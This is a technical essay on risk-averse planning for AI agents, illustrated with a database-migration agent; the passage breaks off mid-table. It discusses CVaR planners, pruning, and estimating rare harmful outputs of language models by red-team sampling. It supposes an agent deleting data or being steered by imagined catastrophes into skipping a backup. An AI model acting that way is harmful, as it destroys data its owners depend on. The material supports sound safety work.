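### Applying caution one step at a time

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) presents a planner for systems that cannot fully observe their current state. The agent with the database, for example, may not know whether the new server's disk is already full. The planner keeps a set of weighted guesses about the current state and calculates the immediate cost of an action under each one. It then takes the CVaR of those costs and adds up the CVaRs over future steps using ordinary averaging.

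Because the method changes only how losses are calculated, it works with existing planners. It also avoids the way error limits compound in nested CVaR. With a 10% tail, the method's error limit multiplies part of the error by 10 once, whereas the limit for nested CVaR multiplies it by 10 at every step, or by 100,000 over five steps.

One experiment ran two planners on four simulated tasks, with 200 guesses and 4 seconds of planning per step, for 500 episodes each. The clearest result came from a pursuit game with danger zones that gave a reward of 10 with 90% probability and a penalty of 90 otherwise. These average to zero, so a planner that maximizes average reward gains nothing by avoiding the zones. One such planner spent about four steps per episode in them. With CVaR over the worst 10% of immediate costs, that fell to 0.04 steps, and the planner still reached its goal every time.

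In a task where a robot had to push an object past an obstacle, the same caution gave a much worse trade-off. Collisions fell from about 2.8 per episode to 1.7, but the robot reached its goal in only 27–33% of episodes, compared with 64–68% for the ordinary planners. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the chosen tail fraction, and the robot would presumably complete more of the tasks with a milder setting. Nested CVaR improved both collision and completion rates with one planner and worsened both with the other.

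The comparison favours their method somewhat, because they tuned every planner to minimise the sum of per-step CVaRs, which is what their method optimises. They acknowledge that their method does not control the worst total loss over a run. If small losses tend to occur together, a plan can look acceptable at every step and still have a severe worst case.

### Searching under a cap

A controller can enforce a cap by charging a penalty for exceeding it and adjusting the penalty as it searches. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, do this in a method called CVaR-MCTS. Leaving out the exploration terms, it scores each action as

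average gain − λ × (CVaR of cost − remaining allowance)

The penalty rate λ starts at zero and rises whenever the estimated CVaR exceeds the allowance. Suppose the designer of the database agent allows a CVaR of 5 over the worst 10% of losses. Migrating at once has a CVaR of 10 and backing up has a CVaR of 0, so their scores are 9.99 − 5λ and 7 + 5λ. The controller switches to backing up once λ passes about 0.3. The allowance shrinks as losses accumulate during the run, which gives the controller a form of the memory that whole-run objectives need.

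Engineers should check how each method defines its risk setting. Zhang and colleagues specify the fraction of the distribution to leave out, so a setting of 0.9 means averaging over the worst 10% of outcomes. In CATSO, 0.9 would mean averaging over the worst 90%, which is close to the plain average.

CVaR-MCTS has a guarantee, but it requires a lot of data. If there is a single type of loss, between 0 and 1 per step, and the tail is the worst 10%, the search must visit each point in the tree about 148,000 times to give 95% confidence that the true CVaR exceeds the cap by no more than 0.1. The required number of visits grows with the inverse square of the tail fraction, so the worst 1% requires about 15 million.

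A second version, W-MCTS, allows for errors in the distribution. It considers every distribution within a certain distance of the observed one and uses a bound on the worst CVaR among them. In practice, this adds a margin to the estimated CVaR, and the margin shrinks as the search revisits that point. The strength of the guarantee depends on a constant the designer chooses. Raising the constant from 1 to 2 doubles the margin, but it can raise the confidence from at most about 73% to more than 99.9%.

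In four driving simulations, CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS both had lower tail costs than ordinary tree search. On the highway, the CVaR over the worst 10% was 0.695 for ordinary search, 0.298 for CVaR-MCTS and 0.236 for W-MCTS, averaged over 30 runs. Average reward also rose, from 0.414 to 0.763 with CVaR-MCTS and 0.836 with W-MCTS. But average reward and average cost add up to almost exactly 1 for every method in all four simulations, so reducing the cost was nearly the same task as raising the reward. The results are therefore little evidence of how much reward would be lost under the cap where the two conflict.

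It is also unclear whether the searches met the cap. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.2 per step, or 4 over a 20-step run, and report CVaRs between 0 and 1. If those figures are per step, even W-MCTS exceeded the cap. If they are totals for the run, ordinary search was already well within it.

### Learned models

All of these methods need a model of what each action might lead to. MuZero, the program in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns its model from experience and then searches with it. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) shows in theory that a model good enough for maximising averages may be useless for a tail objective. For instance, a model that predicts a guaranteed gain of 8.99 from every immediate migration has the correct average, but a controller using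 it would compute a CVaR of 8.99 instead of −91.

*RiskZero* (Yassin and Wen, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) extends MuZero to account for risk. It learns distributions instead of averages and uses them to estimate the risk of the whole run, which then guides the search. Yassin and Wen report that it outperformed earlier risk-sensitive methods on tasks learned from images and on larger combinatorial problems. RiskZero learns those distributions from experience, so a disaster that never occurred in training may well be missing from the model.

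### The average or the tail

The best argument for expected value is that losses average out over many independent decisions. An agent that carries out 10,000 independent migrations should expect about 10 failures, each with a loss of 1,000. Migrating at once every time gains 89,900 on average, while backing up every time gains 70,000. Even the worst 1% of cases, with about 19 failures, give a total of around 80,000. An owner who cares only about the worst 1% of totals should therefore prefer migrating at once. A controller that applied the same CVaR to each migration separately would back up every time and gain 19,900 less on average.

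Caution can sacrifice even more average reward than that. In the treasure problem that Trinh and colleagues used, the safe option yields 2, while going through with the risky one yields 500 with a probability of 40% and loses 10 otherwise, for an average of 194. CATSO and PATSO avoided every loss of 10 by taking the safe option.

Repetition helps only if the failures are independent and the owner can absorb each one. If a single faulty version of the migration tool could destroy all 10,000 databases together, the total outcome would be as lopsided as the outcome of one migration. A company that goes out of business after its first data loss does not collect the gains from the remaining migrations.

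A defender of expected value can answer that the designer set the loss too low. If losing the data would close the company, the designer should enter 10,000 or more instead of 1,000, and the average will then favour backing up. Using the entropic measure is equivalent to measuring harm on an exponential scale and then taking the average. Raising the loss figure is often the cleanest solution, because it makes the designer state how bad the disaster is. It works less well when nobody can agree on a figure, and a cap on the probability of disaster may then be easier to set and defend.

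CVaR also protects against underestimated probabilities. The worst-1% setting treats the failure as 100 times more likely than stated, so it covers an estimate that is too low by up to that factor. But it applies the same factor to a failure rate measured over a million migrations as to a guess. If the main concern is a poor estimate, correcting that estimate is more precise than making the whole objective more cautious.

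### Branches that no run has reached

None of these objectives helps if the search has no record of the disaster. When 200 ordinary runs all miss the failure, as they usually do, the CVaR is 10 for every τ, the entropic score is 10 for every β, and the estimated chance of disaster is zero, which satisfies any cap. The penalty in CVaR-MCTS never rises, because no run records a cost. If one run fails, the estimated CVaR over the worst 1% is −495, and if two or more fail, it is −1,000. None of these estimates is close to the true value of −91.

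The features that seem to guard against this do little in practice. The surcharge in W-MCTS depends on the number of visits to a point in the tree, so it is the same for every action available there and cannot by itself favour the backup. CATSO starts with a count of one at every grid value, so a fixed grid reaching down to −1,000 would record some disasters for every action, including the backup, before any had occurred. The version that Trinh and colleagues tested starts with a grid from 0 to 0.01 and stretches it to fit each new result, so the grid includes −1,000 only after a run has produced it. Pariente and Indelman's planner can likewise miss a rare fault in the present state, because it draws only 200 guesses.

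A controller avoids the problem if it keeps the failure in the tree with its stated probability, because it can then calculate 8.99, −91 or −313 directly from the two outcomes.

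## Estimating very small probabilities and very large losses

The database example assumes that migrating immediately has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000. A real system has to estimate both numbers from past records, a simulator, a predictor trained on data, or a language model's own guess. Fairly small errors in these estimates can change the decision. With a loss of 10,000, backing up is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above about 1 in 3,300. If the system estimates 1 in 1,000 but the true chance is 1 in 4,000, it will make a backup that isn't worthwhile.

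### What a clean record can show

Suppose a company has carried out n migrations without a failure. If each has a failure probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, and under the *rule of three* that value is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean migrations, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. We still can't comfortably rule out the rate in the example, because 5% of companies with that rate would also have a clean record. The company would need about 10,000 clean migrations to bring the bound below 1 in 3,300.

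Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the calculation can make a side effect look more common than it is. A controller that used 3/n as its estimate would have the same problem. After 300 clean migrations, it would put the chance of failure at 1 in 100 and back up against any loss above 290. Using the observed rate of zero is worse, because the controller would never back up. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, gives 1/(n + 2), or about 1 in 300 here, which is a more reasonable figure to put into an average.

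A record with no failures is also weak evidence if nobody looked hard for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the trial studied and for how long. For example, a data migration that corrupted a few rarely used records may count as a success until someone opens them.

The trials must also be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero and near-zero failure rates in AI developers' safety reports. OpenAI's figure comes from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counts tasks, each allowed 30 attempts. Neither count can simply be used as n, and a reported 0% without a count gives no bound. The audit deliberately looked for results near zero, so it does not show how common this kind of reporting is.

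Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should change someone's mind. Suppose an engineer thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. One widely used set of harmful test prompts has 520 prompts, and after that many clean trials the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. A single failure in 520 trials would instead raise it to about 61%. Halving the odds of the higher rate takes about 1,400 clean trials, and cutting them tenfold takes about 4,600. If the lower rate is always half the higher one, the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the higher rate, so even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

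A better test can provide more evidence than a larger sample. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test fails 90% of the time if the system is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. One clean result from it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. For the database, such a test would be a rehearsal that almost always fails when a particular fault is present and rarely fails otherwise.

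### Simulators, predictors and guesses

A simulator can run a million migrations overnight, but it measures only the simulated system's failure rate. If its designers left out power cuts, a million runs without a failure put an upper bound of 3 in a million only on failures unrelated to power. More runs reduce the sampling error but not the error from leaving out power cuts.

Because training usually minimises average error, a learned predictor can do well while giving every migration a zero chance of failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that some common scoring methods are undefined when the estimate is zero, because they take its logarithm or reciprocal. The paper argues for a score that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. That suits a disaster predictor, since a missed failure loses 10,000 and an unnecessary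 backup gives up 3.

Predictors can also overestimate the probability of rare events. One method in the same paper uses the statistics of a language model's internal signals to estimate how often the model will produce a particular rare output. It treats those signals as independent when they are only uncorrelated, and the resulting error is mainly overestimation.

Asking a language model is the easiest way to estimate a small probability, but its estimate is probably the hardest kind to test. If a model gives each of 3,000 migrations a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, about three should fail. One or no failures may mean the estimates are three times too high, but that would also happen about 20% of the time if they were exactly right. Few companies have 3,000 comparable migrations to test with. The estimates may also reflect what people write about, and people write more about disasters than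 about migrations that went smoothly. Recent research has mostly measured how often models produce rare outputs, not how well they estimate the probability of rare events when asked.

### Measuring a language model's rare outputs

Part of the risk in the database example may come from the agent itself, which could, for instance, issue a command that deletes the old copy before the new one is complete. Engineers can estimate how often a model produces such an output, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this with far fewer samples.

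One study estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. It drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small open models, without trying to bypass their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful for 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

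Angell and colleagues used a form of importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, and weighted each answer to correct for the alteration. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

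The comparison becomes less reliable at the lowest probabilities, because 10,000 ordinary samples do not measure them well. When 10 of those samples are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ordinary sampling finds one harmful answer on average and none about 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded the queries where it found none from the comparison. No measurement exists to check their smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one query to Phi-4. The method also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful, and that model's error rate is surely much higher than 5 in a trillion.

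Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of what a deployed system will do. Estimates for many wordings were better predictors. Those from 30% of the reworded queries predicted the worst risks in the other 70% fairly accurately, but the split was random, so most queries in the larger group were probably rewordings of ones already in the smaller group.

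The method needs access to the model's internal workings, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason at length. They explain how to extend it to longer interactions, but they have not tested it on an agent that issues dozens of commands during a migration. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, not an altered copy, and regularly moves the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), also works on commercial models that outsiders can only query. It estimates how often prompts drawn from a specified distribution lead to severe responses, and its developers claim accuracy only in the range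 that direct sampling could check.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose that a simulator puts the chance of a failed migration at 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should use such a figure directly, because it is the probability of failure *if the calculation is sound*. With X for the disaster and A for a sound calculation, the overall probability is

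P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a simulator puts the chance of failure at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator is wrong in some important way, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure if it is. The possibility of error then adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the chance of failure. The total is about 10,000 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

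The correction does not change the decision when the loss is 10,000, because 1 in 100,000 is still well below the threshold of 1 in 3,300. When the loss is 1 million, the original estimate makes migrating at once worth 9.999, but the corrected one makes it worth about 0, so the system should back up instead, which is worth 7.

A 1% chance of serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, despite the obvious stakes. A calculation can be correct and still rest on a bad model. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The underlying theory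 may also be incomplete, as it was when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven would create a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall, more than a million times the bound itself. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw in the argument. They showed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Their corrected bound was lower, at less than 1 in a trillion. Almost no argument about the physical world justifies the confidence of a physicist who, according to *Judicial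 Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), later spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider.

If an estimate of 10% is wrong, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher, but an estimate of 1 in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. A more serious difficulty is that both added numbers are guesses. If the chance of failure when the simulator is wrong were 1 in 10, the answer would be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. For the database, a sensible choice for this chance is the failure rate of migrations in general, since an engineer with no simulator would use that.

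Independent evidence reduces the correction. If two simulators each have a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong only 1 time in 10,000, and the corrected estimate falls to about 1 in 10 million. But two simulators fitted to the same logs probably share errors. Ord and colleagues also suggest testing a model on smaller, more common accidents. For example, an engineer could compare the number of interrupted transfers the simulator predicts with the number recorded.

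The controller should add this allowance once for each action, not once for each branch. If it raised the probability of each of 1,000 separately listed accidents to 1 in 100,000, their combined probability would be 1 in 100, and the system would make backups only because the list was long.

### Imagined losses that take over the search

The size of the loss is often harder to estimate than its probability. Records of past losses leave out companies that closed after losing their data, and the next loss may be larger than any so far. Averaging can make this worse by giving the least certain estimate the most influence. If an owner gives a 90% chance to a loss of 10,000 and a 10% chance to a loss of 1 million, the average is 109,000, and 100,000 of that comes from the 1 million figure, which is the less certain of the two.

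An expected-value calculation sets no limit on the size of the loss someone can name. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) gives the standard illustration, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had named two years earlier. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any such promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, against the one Pascal would lose, so Pascal, who maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

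Language models and the documents they are given can have the same effect on a search. Suppose a model's output includes a branch in which a failed migration sets off a chain of bank failures, with a loss of 10 trillion and a probability of 1 in a billion. The expected loss is 10,000, compared with 10 for the ordinary failure branch. A controller that divided its checks in proportion to expected loss would assign 99.9% of them to the bank failures.

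A safe alternative limits how much a check can be worth, which gives some protection, but only while the model treats that alternative as safe. If the model also imagines that the backup could leak and cause a loss of 100 trillion, again with a probability of 1 in a billion, backing up appears to be worth about −100,000 and migrating at once about −10,000, so the agent migrates without a backup. A perfect check on the imagined leak then appears to be worth about 10,000, whereas before no check could be worth more than 3.

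When the mugger raises his offer from 100 livres to 20,000, Pascal lowers his probability of being paid because he doubts that the man has that much money. He gets into trouble later by agreeing to a single probability for any promise before he hears the amount. This suggests that a controller should have the model specify a loss before estimating its probability. Doing so helps only if the probability falls at least as fast as the loss grows.

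Ord and colleagues give another partial answer in discussing the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. By the same reasoning, a controller should give a disaster with no mechanism the same probability under every action, so that it cannot affect the choice. The bank failures should affect the choice only if there is some reason to think they are more likely after an immediate migration than after a backup. But a vague mechanism is easy to invent, so this precaution will not stop every such branch. In *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value, and the two discuss how far that would protect him.

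### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, regardless of the stakes. People who always maximise expected value will accept bets that almost certainly leave them poor or close to death, which seems needless. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, he suggests a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion but allows it to vary somewhat from person to person. Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion is below this threshold, so Pascal would keep his wallet. The imagined bank failures, at 1 in a billion, are far above it and would still count.

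Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that refusing such bets is worse than accepting them. "Fanaticism" means preferring a tiny chance of a sufficiently large value to a modest value for certain. He argues that people who reject fanaticism must turn down attractive trade-offs, and must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Rejecting fanaticism also makes today's choices depend on events those choices cannot affect, such as events in ancient Egypt.

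*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every position on tiny probabilities has uncomfortable consequences. Its example concerns extra years of life, but the argument also works for losses. A 99.9% chance of losing 1,000 seems clearly worse than a certain loss of 100, and a 99.8% chance of losing 10,000 seems worse again. Each further step multiplies the loss by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 steps, the chance of any loss is below 1 in 10²¹. If every step made things worse, the controller should accept a certain loss of 100 to avoid a loss that will almost certainly never happen.

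Beckstead and Thomas call a theory that accepts this conclusion *reckless*. A *timid* theory denies one of the steps, so at some point a very slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the loss, however large. The remaining option is that each step is worse than the one before but the last is not worse than the first. A controller that ranked actions this way could rank every available action below some other one, so it would have no best action to return.

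Recklessness has further problems in a search tree. Suppose that each deeper level contains a disaster twice as large and half as likely as the one before: a 1-in-2 chance of losing 2, a 1-in-4 chance of losing 4, and so on. Every level adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total depends on how deep the search goes and has no limit. This is the St Petersburg gamble with losses in place of gains. A reckless theory also gives absolute priority to any possibility of an infinite loss, however unlikely. A programmer who assigns forbidden outcomes an infinite loss gets this behaviour by accident. If every action has some chance of such an outcome, they all score minus infinity and the controller cannot rank them.

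The debate is unsettled, but an engineer still has to choose some setting. Beckstead and Thomas think the case against timidity is, if anything, stronger for losses than for gains. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines their argument from distant events and Wilkinson's, and other philosophers take Russell's objections seriously.

### Floors, bounds and caps

A *probability floor* removes branches below a chosen probability. A *bounded loss scale* counts any loss above a set maximum as that maximum. A *budget cap per branch* limits the computing used on any one branch. The table shows how each would affect the imagined bank failures and the leaked backup, with the original failure branch still in the tree.

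| Setting | Action chosen | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | Migrate at once | — |
| Floor of 1 in a million | Back up | Any real danger below the floor, however large |
| Losses bounded at 1 million | Back up | The difference between losing 1 million and losing more |
| At most 5% of checks per branch | Migrate at once, unless a check removes the imagined leak | A full examination of a branch that needs more than 5% |

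*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests ignoring events that a person should expect to happen less than once over all their decisions. An agent that will perform 10,000 migrations would then ignore anything rarer than 1 in 10,000 per migration. But if each migration has a 1-in-20,000 chance of losing 1 million, there is a 39% chance of at least one such loss, and the expected loss per migration is 50, far more than the 3 lost by making a backup. The rule should at least count the decisions of every copy of the agent.

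The effect of a probability floor also depends on how finely the tree divides events, as in the earlier example of a thousand small accidents. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points out that some gambles consist entirely of unlikely outcomes, none of which anyone should ignore. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which applies the floor to the combined probability of an outcome or anything worse. If a thousand accidents would cause equal losses and each has a one-in-a-million chance, this version counts them as a single 1-in-1,000 danger, so a floor of 1 in 10,000 keeps them.

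This version still has an abrupt cutoff. Suppose one migration tool has a 1-in-9,999 chance of losing 10, and an otherwise identical tool has a 1-in-10,001 chance of losing 10 trillion. With a floor of 1 in 10,000, the controller prefers the second tool because it ignores the larger loss. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that below a floor, an agent becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. The controller would therefore assign no value to a nearly free precaution that cut a danger from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in a million.

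Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low chances in the world from low confidence that comes from not knowing how the world works, and defends rounding the second kind down to zero. A controller could then keep a failure rate of 1 in a million that engineers had measured but drop a language model's guess of the same size. This conflicts with the argument of Ord and colleagues, who would raise a poorly supported tiny estimate instead of dropping it. The best way to choose between the two approaches seems to be to check whether the disaster has a known mechanism. Migrations are known to destroy databases, so a simulator's estimate of 1 in a billion for that outcome needs an allowance for error. No one has described how a failed migration would bring down a bank, so a tiny guess for that outcome could be dropped.

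If losses are bounded at 1 million, each imagined disaster adds only 0.001 to the expected loss. The bound can cause a bad choice only when real losses exceed it. Suppose one tool has a 10-in-10,000 chance of losing 1 million and another has a 9-in-10,000 chance of losing 1 billion. The controller calculates expected losses of 1,000 and 900, so it picks the second tool, whose real expected loss is 900,000.

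The designer should apply the bound to each decision separately, not to the company's running total. If an unrelated outage had already caused a loss of 999,000, a bound on the running total would leave room for only 1,000 more. Losing the database would then count as a loss of 1,000 instead of 10,000, and the agent would migrate without a backup because of an outage that has nothing to do with the migration.

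A budget cap leaves every probability and loss unchanged, so it cannot hide a real danger from the final comparison or correct that comparison when an imagined loss dominates it. If each branch is capped at 5% of the budget, a language model that describes the same bank failure in 20 ways can use up the entire budget, so the controller should group branches by cause before applying the cap. If a branch reaches its cap and could still change the decision, the controller should refer it to a person, because the system has no good way to tell a real disaster from an imagined one at that point.

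A probability floor is much safer when losses are also bounded. If the dropped branches have a combined probability of at most 1 in a million and no loss counts for more than 1 million, dropping them changes an action's estimated loss by at most 1. That can't reverse a decision when a backup is better by 7, but it could reverse a closer one. Without a bound on the loss, no floor above zero gives such a guarantee. The floor must also be below the allowance for model error, or the controller will add 1 in 100,000 to a simulator's estimate and then discard the result.

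## Keeping unlikely branches in the search tree

Once a branch has an estimated probability and loss, the controller needs a rule for deciding whether to keep it in the tree. The rule must work before the controller has examined the branch closely, and it must discard most branches to save computation.

### A plain probability threshold

Most chess programs look a fixed number of moves ahead. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) describes a program that searches every position with more than a 1-in-10-million chance of lying on the line that two perfect players would follow. In the simplest version, the program divides a position's probability equally among the legal moves, so the search stops after five moves if there are 35 legal moves at every turn, but after fifteen if there are only three. The program therefore follows forced sequences, such as a series of checks, much further than a fixed-depth search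 would. The simple version scored about 53% against a similarly simple fixed-depth program, and it improved further when a neural network estimated which moves were likely to be best.

The threshold is easy to set and needs no estimate of the loss. It suits chess partly because Giraffe's probabilities describe moves that players choose, so an opponent's most damaging reply counts as probable because it is damaging. A failed migration, however, is a chance event, and a larger potential loss does not make it more likely.

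Giraffe also divides probability among its own possible moves. If the database agent made ten two-way choices before migrating, the same rule would lower the failure branch's probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million, even though an agent that had made those choices would still face a 1 in 1,000 risk. A designer who borrows the rule should multiply only the probabilities of chance events.

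A learned estimate can also be wrong. The network ranked the best move outside its top eleven about 10% of the time, and about 13% of the time when the best move was not a winning capture. A tight threshold would tend to cut these low-ranked best moves first.

### Scaling the threshold by the loss

A better rule limits how much pruning can change an action's value. Suppose the controller discards branches with a combined probability of q and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The action's true value is

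(1 − q) × (average of the kept branches) + q × (average of the discarded branches)

but the controller uses only the average of the kept branches. Its error is q times the difference between the two averages, which is at most

q × (best possible result − worst possible result)

In the database example, results range from +10 to −10,000, a spread of 10,010. Without the failure branch, migrating at once appears to be worth 3 more than backing up. If q is the total probability of the discarded branches, pruning cannot have reversed the choice as long as q × 10,010 is less than 3, so q must stay below about 0.0003. The failure branch has a probability of 0.001, so it must stay in the tree. If the loss is only 1,000, the limit rises to about 0.003, and the controller can safely drop the branch because migrating is the right choice even with the branch included.

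To apply the rule, the controller keeps a running total of the probability it has discarded from each action. Before acting, it adds the totals for the two actions it is comparing and multiplies the sum by the range. If the result is larger than the gap between the two actions, the controller restores the discarded branches with the largest probability times loss.

This rule still works if the failure is split into a thousand one-in-a-million accidents. The controller can drop at most 299 of them, and the other 701 lower the value of migrating to about 3, well below the 7 for backing up.

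When two actions are nearly equal, the rule allows almost no pruning. The designer can instead limit the average loss from choosing the wrong action, which also cannot exceed q times the range. If the designer accepts an average loss of 0.1 per decision, the search can discard branches with a total probability of about 1 in 100,000, however close the actions are.

A controller that uses CVaR needs a stricter pruning limit, because CVaR gives more weight to the tail. The limit shrinks in proportion to the tail fraction. For a loss of 1,000, it falls from 0.003 to 0.00003 when CVaR covers the worst 1% of outcomes, so the search has to keep the failure branch.

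Using one range for every branch wastes some of the allowance. Suppose there is a 1-in-500 chance that the migration finishes late, for a loss of 1. Dropping that branch changes the average by only about 0.02, but its probability is nearly seven times the whole limit of 0.0003. The controller can prune more if it multiplies each branch's probability by that branch's own worst case, but someone has to set the worst cases in advance. Any branch that could affect the only copy of the data should be assigned the full 10,000 as its worst case.

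### Cutting actions that cannot win

*Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (Dearden and Boutilier, 2013) describes two rules for dropping an action from the search once it can no longer be the best choice.

*Utility pruning* assumes that everything the controller has not examined will turn out as well as possible. In one example, no outcome can be worth more than 10. The controller has examined one outcome of an action, which contributes 3.5 to the action's value. The other two outcomes have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, so they can add at most 3, and the action can be worth at most 6.5. If another action is worth 7, the controller can skip the other two outcomes.

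Under this rule, the controller cannot skip the failure branch in the database example. Suppose it has already valued backing up at 7. If it examines the successful migration first, that outcome contributes 9.99 and the total could still reach 10, so it must examine the failure too. If it examines the failure first, that outcome contributes −10, and even the best result in the other branch would bring the total only to −0.01, so it can skip the success. Dearden and Boutilier recommend starting with the most probable outcomes, but when losses are very unequal, starting with the largest product of probability and loss may save more work.

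*Expectation pruning* needs a quick estimate of every outcome's value and a limit on how wrong those estimates can be. Suppose the estimates are accurate to within 1 and the best action so far is worth 7. An action whose estimates average 4 can be worth at most 5, so the controller drops it without searching further.

If the error limit is too small, the controller can drop an action it should keep. Estimates fitted to past migrations that all succeeded would value migrating at once at 10 and backing up at 7. With an error limit of 1, the controller would drop the backup. The estimate for migrating is actually wrong by 10.01, and with a limit that large the controller would keep both actions.

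Dearden and Boutilier tested both rules on a simulated robot that delivers coffee and snacks. The work dates from the 1990s, so only the proportions still matter. At a depth of five steps, utility pruning removed about 20% of the search and saved 15–20% of the time. Expectation pruning was slower than no pruning, because the program had to check all of an action's outcomes before cutting any. Dearden and Boutilier suggest using expectation pruning only near the root of the tree, where each cut removes the most. Values in this task ran from −15 to 20, so the test included no rare disasters. However, utility pruning is safe with losses of any size as long as the best-case figure is right.

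### Reserving places for large losses

The controller can also reserve part of its capacity for branches with large possible losses. If a system keeps 20 unfinished lines of reasoning at a time, it might reserve two places for those with the largest possible losses, regardless of their scores. A tree search with 200 simulated runs might send 20 of them through the failure branch.

A quota requires only a rough ranking of losses, and the designer knows in advance how much it will increase sampling error in the rest of the search. Reserving 20 of 200 runs raises that error by about 5%. The controller must still weight the failure by its stated probability. If it averaged all 200 runs equally, migrating at once would appear to be worth −991.

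However, a quota does not guarantee anything about the quality of the decision. If 30 branches qualify for two places, the controller still drops 28, and imagined catastrophes will usually rank above real ones. A sensible controller would use the loss-scaled rule wherever probabilities are available and reserve the quota for plausible dangers whose probabilities nobody can estimate. As with a budget cap, it should first group those dangers by cause.

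### How exploration settings decide visits

In Monte Carlo tree search, a branch can stay in the tree and never receive a simulated run, which has the same effect as pruning it. This happens easily when a neural network guides the search. Before any runs, the network gives each move a *prior*, its estimate of how likely the move is. The controller then picks the move with the highest sum of average value and the bonus

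c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where P is the move's prior, N is the number of runs that have reached this point in the tree, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant.

Suppose an untried move starts with a value 0.3 below the leading move's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring the leading move's own bonus, which shrinks as its runs accumulate, the untried move gets its first run when c · P · √N reaches 0.3. The number of runs needed is therefore

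N = (0.3 / (c · P))²

With c = 1.5, this gives:

| Prior | Runs before the first visit |
|---|---|
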